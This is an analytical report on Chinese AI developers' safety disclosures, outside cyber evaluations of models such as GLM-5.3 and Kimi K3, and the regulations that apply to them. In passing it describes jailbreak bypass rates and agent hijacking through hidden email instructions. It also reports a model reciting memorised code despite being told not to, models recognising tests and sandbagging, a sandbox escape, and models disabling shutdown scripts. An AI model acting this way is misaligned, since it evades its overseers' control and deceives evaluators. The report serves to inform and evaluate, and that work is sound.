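Cost is the least convincing explanation, because Alibaba's safety evaluation of Qwen2 filled less than a page of its report and the company has far more money and computing power now than it did in 2024.

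## What outside tests found

Government institutes, security firms and an American competitor have tested several Chinese models whose developers published little about safety. Most of these tests concern hacking, partly because a program can check whether an attack worked, while nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen.

In September 2026 Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to bypass restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own, as agents at American companies had. The total is hard to interpret because it excludes studies that tested for such behaviour and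 found none.

### GLM-5.3

At least four organisations published tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 within about ten weeks of its weights' release. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published first, on 17 September 2026. AsiaOne reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking and estimated it was around four months behind leading American systems.

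Anthropic followed on 29 September with a test of the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Even the lowest rate leaves little protection, since only 13% of attackers would fail twice in a row if each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success.

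The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has probably prepared its own models for simple attacks, so this result doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail. The rates for GLM-5.3 may also depend on where Anthropic ran the model, because a test of the downloaded weights would leave out Z.AI's systems for screening requests.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it gains if customers see open ones as reckless. But it also reported that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, the model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking skill. That result is awkward for Anthropic's business, and a company that only wanted to belittle a rival probably would not have published it, although it also supports Anthropic's argument that dangerous abilities are spreading.

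The gap between 12% and 14% is much narrower than in Z.AI's own ExploitBench figures, where GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by almost 24 points. Both results can be right, because Anthropic used a different measure and may have used an older version of Mythos.

A 12% success rate also understates the risk, because an attacker can run the model more than once. If attempts were independent, GLM-5.3 would have a 72% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and Mythos would have a 78% chance. The real chances are probably lower, since a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will often fail again.

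Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.AI's own ExploitBench results.

### Attacks with many stages

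The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test of 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In those three, it moved through the simulated networks, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts.

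A scenario counted as complete after a single success, so the result shows what the model can do but not how reliably. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Irregular used the official weights, so this result applies to the model people download. The lack of refusals is weaker evidence of bad safeguards than Anthropic's bypass rates, because Z.AI designed GLM-5.3 to help with authorised security testing and the model may have treated the simulations as authorised tests. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on Irregular's report.

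Irregular also found a weakness in a common way of testing hacking skill, in which testers often plant a flaw in a well-known open-source program and ask the model to find it. A model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. Code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

This didn't break any of that test's rules, and Irregular has seen closed models do it too. But it means a high score may partly reflect memory. Z.AI's precautions against looking up answers don't solve this problem, because the model may have seen the code during training.

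In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and reached correct answers that way. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking. But the model may not always be able to tell recalled code from code it has worked out, in which case "cheated" is too strong. Either way, a company that gives such a model access to its systems should not assume that it will follow a restriction. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

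### Months behind the best closed models

Testers often express a model's ability as a lag, meaning how many months earlier the best closed models reached the same level. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its overall lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking. Barry puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

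| Tester | Model | Ability compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI and Epoch AI differ by two or three months on how far behind GLM-5.3 is, which is unsurprising given how much the choice of test matters. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier.

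UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Because the same organisation made both estimates, they show more clearly that the gap in hacking had narrowed by the middle of 2026.

A lag is useful mainly as an estimate of warning time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Four months is enough time for defenders to fix many flaws, but probably not for every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

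### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July, so people could read a government assessment before they could download the model. Few developers in SemiAnalysis's count published findings on their own models as quickly.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

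Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on 20 of them on average. This suggests that Kimi K3 rarely succeeds, though a model with a 7% success rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of failing on all 41.

The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete.

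| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws where it could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete attack that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulation was easier than most real networks. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed.

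The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. They did not give a refusal rate or report on requests outside hacking.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but members of the public would have faced those safeguards. Kimi K3 may therefore have been more useful to an ordinary criminal in July 2026 than a stronger American model that blocked the request.

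The assessment was also narrower than the institutes' usual ones. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Repeating the test on Moonshot's own service might now give a different result because of the restrictions on offensive hacking that Concordia AI noted in October.

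Anzen Research tested how Kimi K3 tends to behave, which the two institutes had not examined. The misalignment and persuasion results differed several-fold between two configurations of the model. Some of the refusal figures also reflected filters run by the company hosting it. Anzen published all its logs and settings, so others can check which figures describe Kimi K3 itself.

OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also got out of a secure test environment in Britain. During cybersecurity tests, it used a configuration flaw to reach the internet, but it caused no direct harm. The report is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and credits the disclosure to Frontier Security. The word "Escapes" makes the incident sound more dramatic than it was, since the testers had left a way out and had set the model to look for security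 holes. The incident is still a useful warning that a test environment may be less secure than its testers believe.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an agent sorting a family's email might open a message ordering it to send the whole inbox to a stranger, and obey. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions.

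According to a Just Security article, one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online fraud. The article calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and cites five CAISI reports since January 2025. Its author also wants the United States to take direct action to degrade China's AI developers, so the generalisation is worth checking against the underlying tests.

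Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is a partial exception. NIST (2026) reported on 17 July that it appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, but those models were a weak group. NIST adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. CAISI's full assessment also uses some of Z.AI's own results alongside independent tests, so its conclusions about the model's abilities are not fully independent of the company.

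CAISI's evaluations cover political bias as well as safety. In its 2025 work on DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of release, also covered censorship. A buyer may well care about political bias, but it doesn't indicate whether a model would help with an attack.

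CAISI's comparisons call for some caution because it works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. However, its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 24%, almost the same as the 24.4% that Z.AI published. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 test is a further check, though Britain is an American ally and hardly neutral.

### Models that recognise tests

Most behavioural tests assume that a model treats a made-up situation as real. Neo Research, a Singapore lab, found that Chinese models recognised safety tests, and reported in June 2026 that several of them also changed their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of evaluation awareness, according to Constantin.

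To see whether a model will use a password without permission, a tester might tell it that it manages a small firm's accounts and that the owner has left the password in a shared file. If the model suspects a test, it may behave better than it would at a real firm, or it may behave worse because it thinks nobody will be hurt. Its suspicion therefore makes the result less reliable, without showing whether its real behaviour would be better or worse.

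A model can recognise a test and still act as it would have otherwise, so Kimi K2.6's 60% awareness score does not mean that 60% of its safety results are wrong. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 recognised almost every test, and often identified its purpose, even where it showed no misaligned behaviour. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, a tester has to vary how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the decision the same, then see whether the model's choices change.

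Measuring test awareness is difficult too. Testers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be an evaluation" in a model's written reasoning, but a model may notice a test without writing that down. A rising score could therefore partly mean that models make such remarks more often when they notice a test. Training a model not to make them would lower its score without making it less aware of tests.

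A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem in tests of hacking ability. Even if Kimi K3 knew that the simulated company network was a test, it still had to find its way through 32 steps and could not fake a success. A model could deliberately do badly, however, so the tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are fairly good evidence of what the models can do but weaker evidence of their limits.

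In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The foreword compares Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and the committee plainly wants Americans to use less of both. The conclusion about evaluations is reasonable, but it also applies to American models, which recognise tests and use memorised code too.

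### Chinese testers

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, runs the most ambitious Chinese effort to compare developers, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform began in 2025 with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, which Chinese companies' own documents mostly leave out.

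In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

A risk index can rise while safeguards improve if models' abilities grow faster. Suppose an index multiplies a model's hacking ability by the share of harmful requests it helps with. If its ability rises from 10 to 40 and better safeguards cut the share from 50% to 40%, the index more than triples, from 5 to 16.

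Concordia's headline findings describe trends across the field, so they don't show which of the nine companies improved. Comparing the May and August findings needs care because the platform changed versions in between, and a new set of tests can raise or lower an index even if the models stay the same.

CAICT, the state-linked research institute, works more like a certification body. Companies could register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT planned to test the models in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results.

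It is unclear whether those results name every model with its score, though CAICT identified the developers in its earlier assessment of open coding models. A certificate shows that a model met CAICT's standard, but a buyer choosing between two certified models would need to know if one refused 95% of malicious requests and the other 70%.

Registration is also voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay out of the assessment, and the models it covers may be safer than the rest. CAISI and Concordia don't depend on companies to volunteer, and the developer of an open-weight model can't easily keep it out of their tests.

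### The companies' own disclosures

The table compares the companies' documents with the outside tests. "Unconfirmed" again means that the company may or may not have published a result.

| Company | What it had disclosed | What outside testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3's hacking scores, without refusal or jailbreak rates | Similar growth in hacking ability; safeguards that failed 64% to 100% of the time |
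| Moonshot | Red-team table for Kimi K2; Kimi K3 unconfirmed | Kimi K3 completed one of ten network attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying |
| DeepSeek | R1's jailbreak rates, eight months late; nothing at V4's launch | 2025 models far easier to jailbreak than American ones |
| Alibaba | Harmful-answer rates for Qwen2; none in the Qwen3 report | Its coding models were among those CAICT assessed |

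The outside tests described here do not include flagship models from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun. These models may be safer or more dangerous than GLM-5.3. Testers tend to choose models that are very capable, easy to download or famous, which leaves out an app like Doubao even though hundreds of millions of people use it.

Where companies published figures, outside tests mostly confirmed them. CAISI and Z.AI agree on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, and the Japanese institute found the same kind of jump between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's own report showed that R1 was easy to jailbreak without its filter, and CAISI also found DeepSeek's models vulnerable. These results give some reassurance that the companies reported their figures honestly.

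The companies' omissions are the more serious problem. Z.AI described its safeguards for GLM-5.3 without giving a failure rate, and Anthropic then found that the rate was very high. The model card gave readers a good idea of how well GLM-5.3 could hack, but not of how easily users could get it to do so.

### Disclosure and test results

The available tests cannot show whether companies that disclose more also make safer models, and the evidence for individual companies is mixed. Z.AI has the most regular record of disclosure. Its GLM-5.2 may have resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but GLM-5.3's safeguards did badly. DeepSeek wrote the most detailed safety report of the start-ups, but the model it described was very easy to jailbreak.

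Nearly all the results come from three companies, Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models were given different tests at different times. Even with identical tests, three companies would be too few to show whether disclosure is related to safety. If the two were unrelated, there would still be a one in six chance that the companies ranked in the same order on both.

It is also unclear whether a high score is good or bad. GLM-5.3 scored high on hacking, which makes it useful to security teams but dangerous if criminals use it. Companies with more capable models have more to test and more reason to report it, so the companies that disclose more could have higher danger scores even if disclosure made every model somewhat safer. A fair comparison would have to use models of similar ability and examine their safeguards.

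A better study would run the same tests on all nine companies' flagship models, both through the companies' own services and, where possible, on downloaded weights. Researchers could then rank the companies by disclosure and by how well their safeguards held up. With only nine companies, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.7 (1 means identical order) before chance became an unlikely explanation. Concordia's platform is the closest existing design because it runs the same tests on many developers' models.

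## What Chinese rules require companies to test, file and publish

A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot has almost certainly tested it, because it has to file a security assessment with the regulator. No rule requires the company to show that assessment to anyone else. China Economic Review notes that companies could have tested models privately, and they quite likely did for the models behind public services. But the required tests mostly check for unacceptable answers, and a model offered only for download may not need a filing.

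### How a company files

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

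A start-up in Beijing that wants to launch an AI service first assesses its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards, or hires a testing firm to do so. It then sends the report to the city's CAC office, along with the user agreement, its rules for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The local office reviews the file, usually tests the model itself, and passes the case to the national CAC. If the national CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.

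The CAC had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. Each entry gives the model's name, the company, the region and the date, but no test scores. A parent can check whether a homework app uses a filed model, but not how often the model gave a harmful answer in testing. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model through an API register with the local office through a simpler process.

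Regulators can also inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. The Measures oblige inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, so the CAC may know much more about a model than its users do. The Measures don't prohibit a company from publishing its own assessment, so a company that has filed one and published nothing has chosen to keep it private.

### The questions and pass marks

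The current national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the standards committee TC260 published in early 2024. TC260-003 set these minimum sizes and pass marks for testing a model's answers, and the national standard keeps the same approach:

| Type of question | Questions in the set | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
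|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (such as privacy), and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Companies must also inspect at least 4,000 pieces of their training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

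The third row of the table is a good feature of the standard because it includes questions about Chinese history, politics and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive topic. Alibaba's published safety table for Qwen2 had no such check.

The pass marks apply to each set of questions as a whole, so a model can pass without being safe on every subject. Of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, a company needs to include only 20 on any one risk. A model that answered all 20 questions on terrorism and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96%. In a random sample of 300, it would fail about 12 questions, and the pass mark allows 15. This is an extreme case, and the local office's own testing might well catch it.

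The letter T in the standard's name means it is recommended, not compulsory. But regulators use it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

### Models offered for download

The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, and they mention APIs but not downloads. They also exempt developers who do not offer their technology to the public in China. Most naturally read, they do not require a filing just for publishing weights. If StepFun posted a small mathematics model for download without running a public service on it, it would probably have nothing to file. A company in Chengdu that then built a public tutoring app on those weights would have to file for the app.

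This gap probably affects many of the releases that SemiAnalysis counted, since companies publish small variants that they never offer as services. It matters less for flagship models, which companies usually also use in their own chatbots. But a company may file for a version with filters that aren't released with the weights. For a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was easy to jailbreak without its filter, approval of the hosted service would be very weak evidence that the downloaded model is safe.

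Users abroad have even less protection, because the Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. The CAC's review is not meant to assess whether a hospital in Brazil can safely run a Chinese model on its own computers.

### TC260's framework

TC260 also covers much more serious dangers than the filing tests do in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 3.0, the third version in three years, on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes, companies and bodies including the CAC's own data and technology centre worked on it under the CAC's guidance.

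In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether humans will be able to control the speed and direction of its development. The committee also describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. A box in the text lists cases reported in the industry, including models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems.

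In a separate section on hacking, TC260 warns that people can now launch complex attacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language. It separately warns that an agent with a legitimate task might start an attack on its own because breaking into a system helps it finish. The framework also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, although it names promoting innovation as the first priority.

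TC260 identifies weaknesses in closed models as well as open ones. It says that the developer alone designs a closed model's safeguards and that outsiders find them hard to audit. This is a good argument for publishing test results, and it applies to the services of all nine companies.

The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing companies, and expects companies that follow it to win more trust from users. In a fuller version of the same television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. But the framework alone gives regulators no power to punish a company that crosses them.

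### Passing without a test for severe harm

SemiAnalysis argues that a Chinese lab can meet every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. The filing standard supports this claim, because it counts a refusal as a pass even if the model has the dangerous knowledge. The standard is even less suited to hacking agents, since it tests a model's answers to questions and includes no tasks where the model tries to break into a system.

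Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing still needs work, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang said there is no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. Jailbreak tests would be part of testing safeguards. CAICT also wrote in January 2026 that safety testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods did not fit AI well.

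The claim is convincing for the published rules, but it may not describe everything the government asks for. The CAC could privately tell a company to test a powerful model for hacking or biological risks before launch, and outsiders might never hear of it. A company might also run such tests because it expects regulators to ask.

Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, writes that the US and Chinese governments are both tightening oversight of frontier AI, and that China is considering controls on model weights. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the previous version of the framework as a roadmap for standards and saw in it a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

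The history of the filing standard partly supports this view. TC260-003 was also a technical document without the force of law, but regulators applied it to filings, and within about 14 months it became the basis for a national standard. The same could happen to parts of Framework 3.0. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that worked on the framework, told 央广网 that the evaluation system combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If officials added hacking and loss of control to those checks, SemiAnalysis's claim would soon be out of date.

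The two views are compatible, since SemiAnalysis describes the present rules and the others describe a trend. But stricter testing might not lead to more public disclosure. China could require a biological-risk evaluation of every flagship model and still have companies send the results only to the CAC.

### Voluntary commitments

Some of the nine companies have promised to publish more than the law requires. Z.AI was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework was to explain when a risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below that level. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

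In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Chinese commitments, drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to CAICT. The companies promised to test their models before release, protect data and be more open about their safety practices.

| Commitments | Signatories among the nine | What they promised to publish | Whether they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Z.AI and MiniMax | A framework for severe risks by February 2025 | No sign of one from either by autumn 2025 |
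| Chinese industry alliance, 2024 | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI, among others | Safety practices and models' abilities and limits | In part, and unevenly |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. None of the nine Chinese companies is among them. The list is recent enough to include Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, so Z.AI and MiniMax had missed the deadline by at least seven months. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, lists frameworks for five American companies but none for Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

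The small American start-up Magic published a policy, so size is a poor excuse for missing the deadline. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also published policies, so the practice had spread beyond American companies. Z.AI later delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the kind of decision a framework is meant to govern. DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, has now published the kind of risk policy that the signatories promised.

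The Chinese alliance's promise is harder to judge because "safety practices" is such a broad term. DeepSeek's report on R1 satisfies it well. Alibaba's report on Qwen3, published five months after the signing, describes the models' abilities in detail but gives no rate of harmful answers. Neither set of commitments clearly required test scores for every model, so a company could keep its commitments without adding to SemiAnalysis's count.

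### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does require publication. Since January 2026, a developer releasing a frontier model has had to publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for catastrophic risks and a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

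California's SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. The newest Chinese flagships are larger, but even a model that used 100 billion weights for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens would reach about a quarter of the threshold. SB 53 may therefore not cover any of the nine companies yet, and California could find it hard to enforce the law against a company with no business there.

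The EU's AI Act is more likely to apply to them. It covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The hypothetical model with 40 trillion training tokens would be well over that threshold. Its developer would have to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and would also have to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

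But the Act, like the Chinese filing system, mostly directs safety findings to the regulator. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where the public needs them. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developers. SB 53 and the European code overlap enough that METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for both, marking which parts come from each.

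European rules may already have influenced DeepSeek. The title of its December policy uses the Act's term "systemic risk", and the four dangers it covers (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) closely match the four that signatories to the European code must assess. A company that wants to keep offering models in Europe would have good reason to write such a policy, though DeepSeek may simply have borrowed a sensible list.

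### What Chinese experts and officials write

SemiAnalysis's study also reviews 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials, and separates technical scientists from officials. This is useful because a scientist can warn about a danger without proposing what to do, while an official's text usually has to fit government policy.

Some leading Chinese scientists have taken extreme risks from AI seriously. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed a joint statement in Beijing with Western researchers. The statement called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction or deceive their developers.

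CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as a powerful but governable technology. International rivalry also affects what they write. On the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, China's foreign ministry rebuked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for an essay that combined warnings about AI with talk of a race between democracies and authoritarian states. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. An official who opposes American proposals may therefore agree about the danger but object to who is writing the rules.

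A count of texts doesn't measure each one's influence. A newspaper essay and a TC260 framework would each count as one of the 102, but regulators may use only the framework to judge companies. The framework is also the clearest sign that the scientists' concerns have reached official documents, since it discusses self-improvement and deception at length. The filing tests, which companies must pass, don't yet measure either.

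## How open-weight release relates to disclosure

The five start-ups published safety results for 6.3% of their releases, and the four large groups for 2.0%. The start-ups also publish the weights of more of their best models, but there is only weak evidence that companies that are more open about weights are also more open about tests. Alibaba is a counterexample, since it has released the weights of a great many models but safety results for very few.

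### The nine companies compared

The table's middle column covers the best-known flagships of 2026. The last column covers all releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, so it excludes Hy4, Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and M4, which came out later.

| Company | Flagships of 2026 with public weights | Releases with a safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1 of 4 (Qwen3.8-Max) | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 1 of 1 (Hy4) | 0.8% |
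| ByteDance | Unconfirmed | 1.7% |
| Baidu | Unconfirmed | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 1 (V4-Pro) | 6.3% for the five start-ups together |
| Moonshot | 2 of 2 (Kimi K2.6 and K3) | As above |
| Z.AI | At least 3 of 4 (GLM-5.4 unconfirmed) | As above |
| MiniMax | 0 of 1 so far (M4's weights promised) | As above |
| StepFun | Unconfirmed | As above |

At least six of the eight start-up flagships have public weights, compared with two of the five from Alibaba and Tencent. The link between open weights and safety results comes only from this difference between the start-ups and the two large companies. It does not hold between Alibaba and Tencent themselves, because Tencent opened its flagship and has the lowest share of results, while Alibaba opened one of its four flagships and has the highest.

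Even the difference between the groups could come mostly from one company. If, for example, Z.AI accounted for 12 of the start-ups' 20 results and 40 of their 317 releases, the other four start-ups would have 8 results for 277 releases, or 2.9%, the same rate as Alibaba.

The start-ups also differ from the large groups in size, how many variants they release and how often they write technical reports. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but they all correlate with open-weight release, and nine companies are too few to separate the effects.

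The relationship seems to be reversed outside China, where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagships closed and publish long safety evaluations, while Meta and Mistral, two of the best-known Western developers of open models, publish much less. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, that Meta's safety framework doesn't commit the company to public disclosure, and that the French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs. Openness therefore doesn't seem to determine whether a company publishes safety tests.

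Comparing open and closed models from the same company would be more informative, because its size and habits would be roughly the same for both. Alibaba's record shows no clear pattern. Its open Qwen2 had a table of harmful answers, but its open Qwen3 did not, and the closed Qwen4-Max came with safety claims instead of scores. Three models are too few to settle the question. SemiAnalysis's 857 releases might be enough if someone sorted each company's releases into open and closed and compared how often each group came with safety disclosures.

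Testing could also affect whether a company releases its weights. A company that finds a serious danger in its tests has a reason to keep the weights private that it would not have had without testing. If this were common, the companies that test most thoroughly would release weights less often than the others.

### From launch to technical report

Open releases usually follow a similar sequence, though some companies skip or combine steps. The table shows where safety results have been missing or late.

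| Step | What the public gets | What happened to the safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on the company's service | The model behind the company's filters | Z.AI described GLM-5.3's safeguards without failure rates |
| Weights and licence | Files that anyone can run and change | Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's weights before any report or model card |
| Model card on the download page | Instructions and benchmark scores | GLM-5.3's card has hacking scores but no refusal rates |
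| Technical report, the same day or later | How the company built the model | Qwen2's came a month late; Qwen3's and V4's have no safety scores |
| Revised report or journal paper | More detail, sometimes after referees' questions | R1's safety tests came about eight months late |

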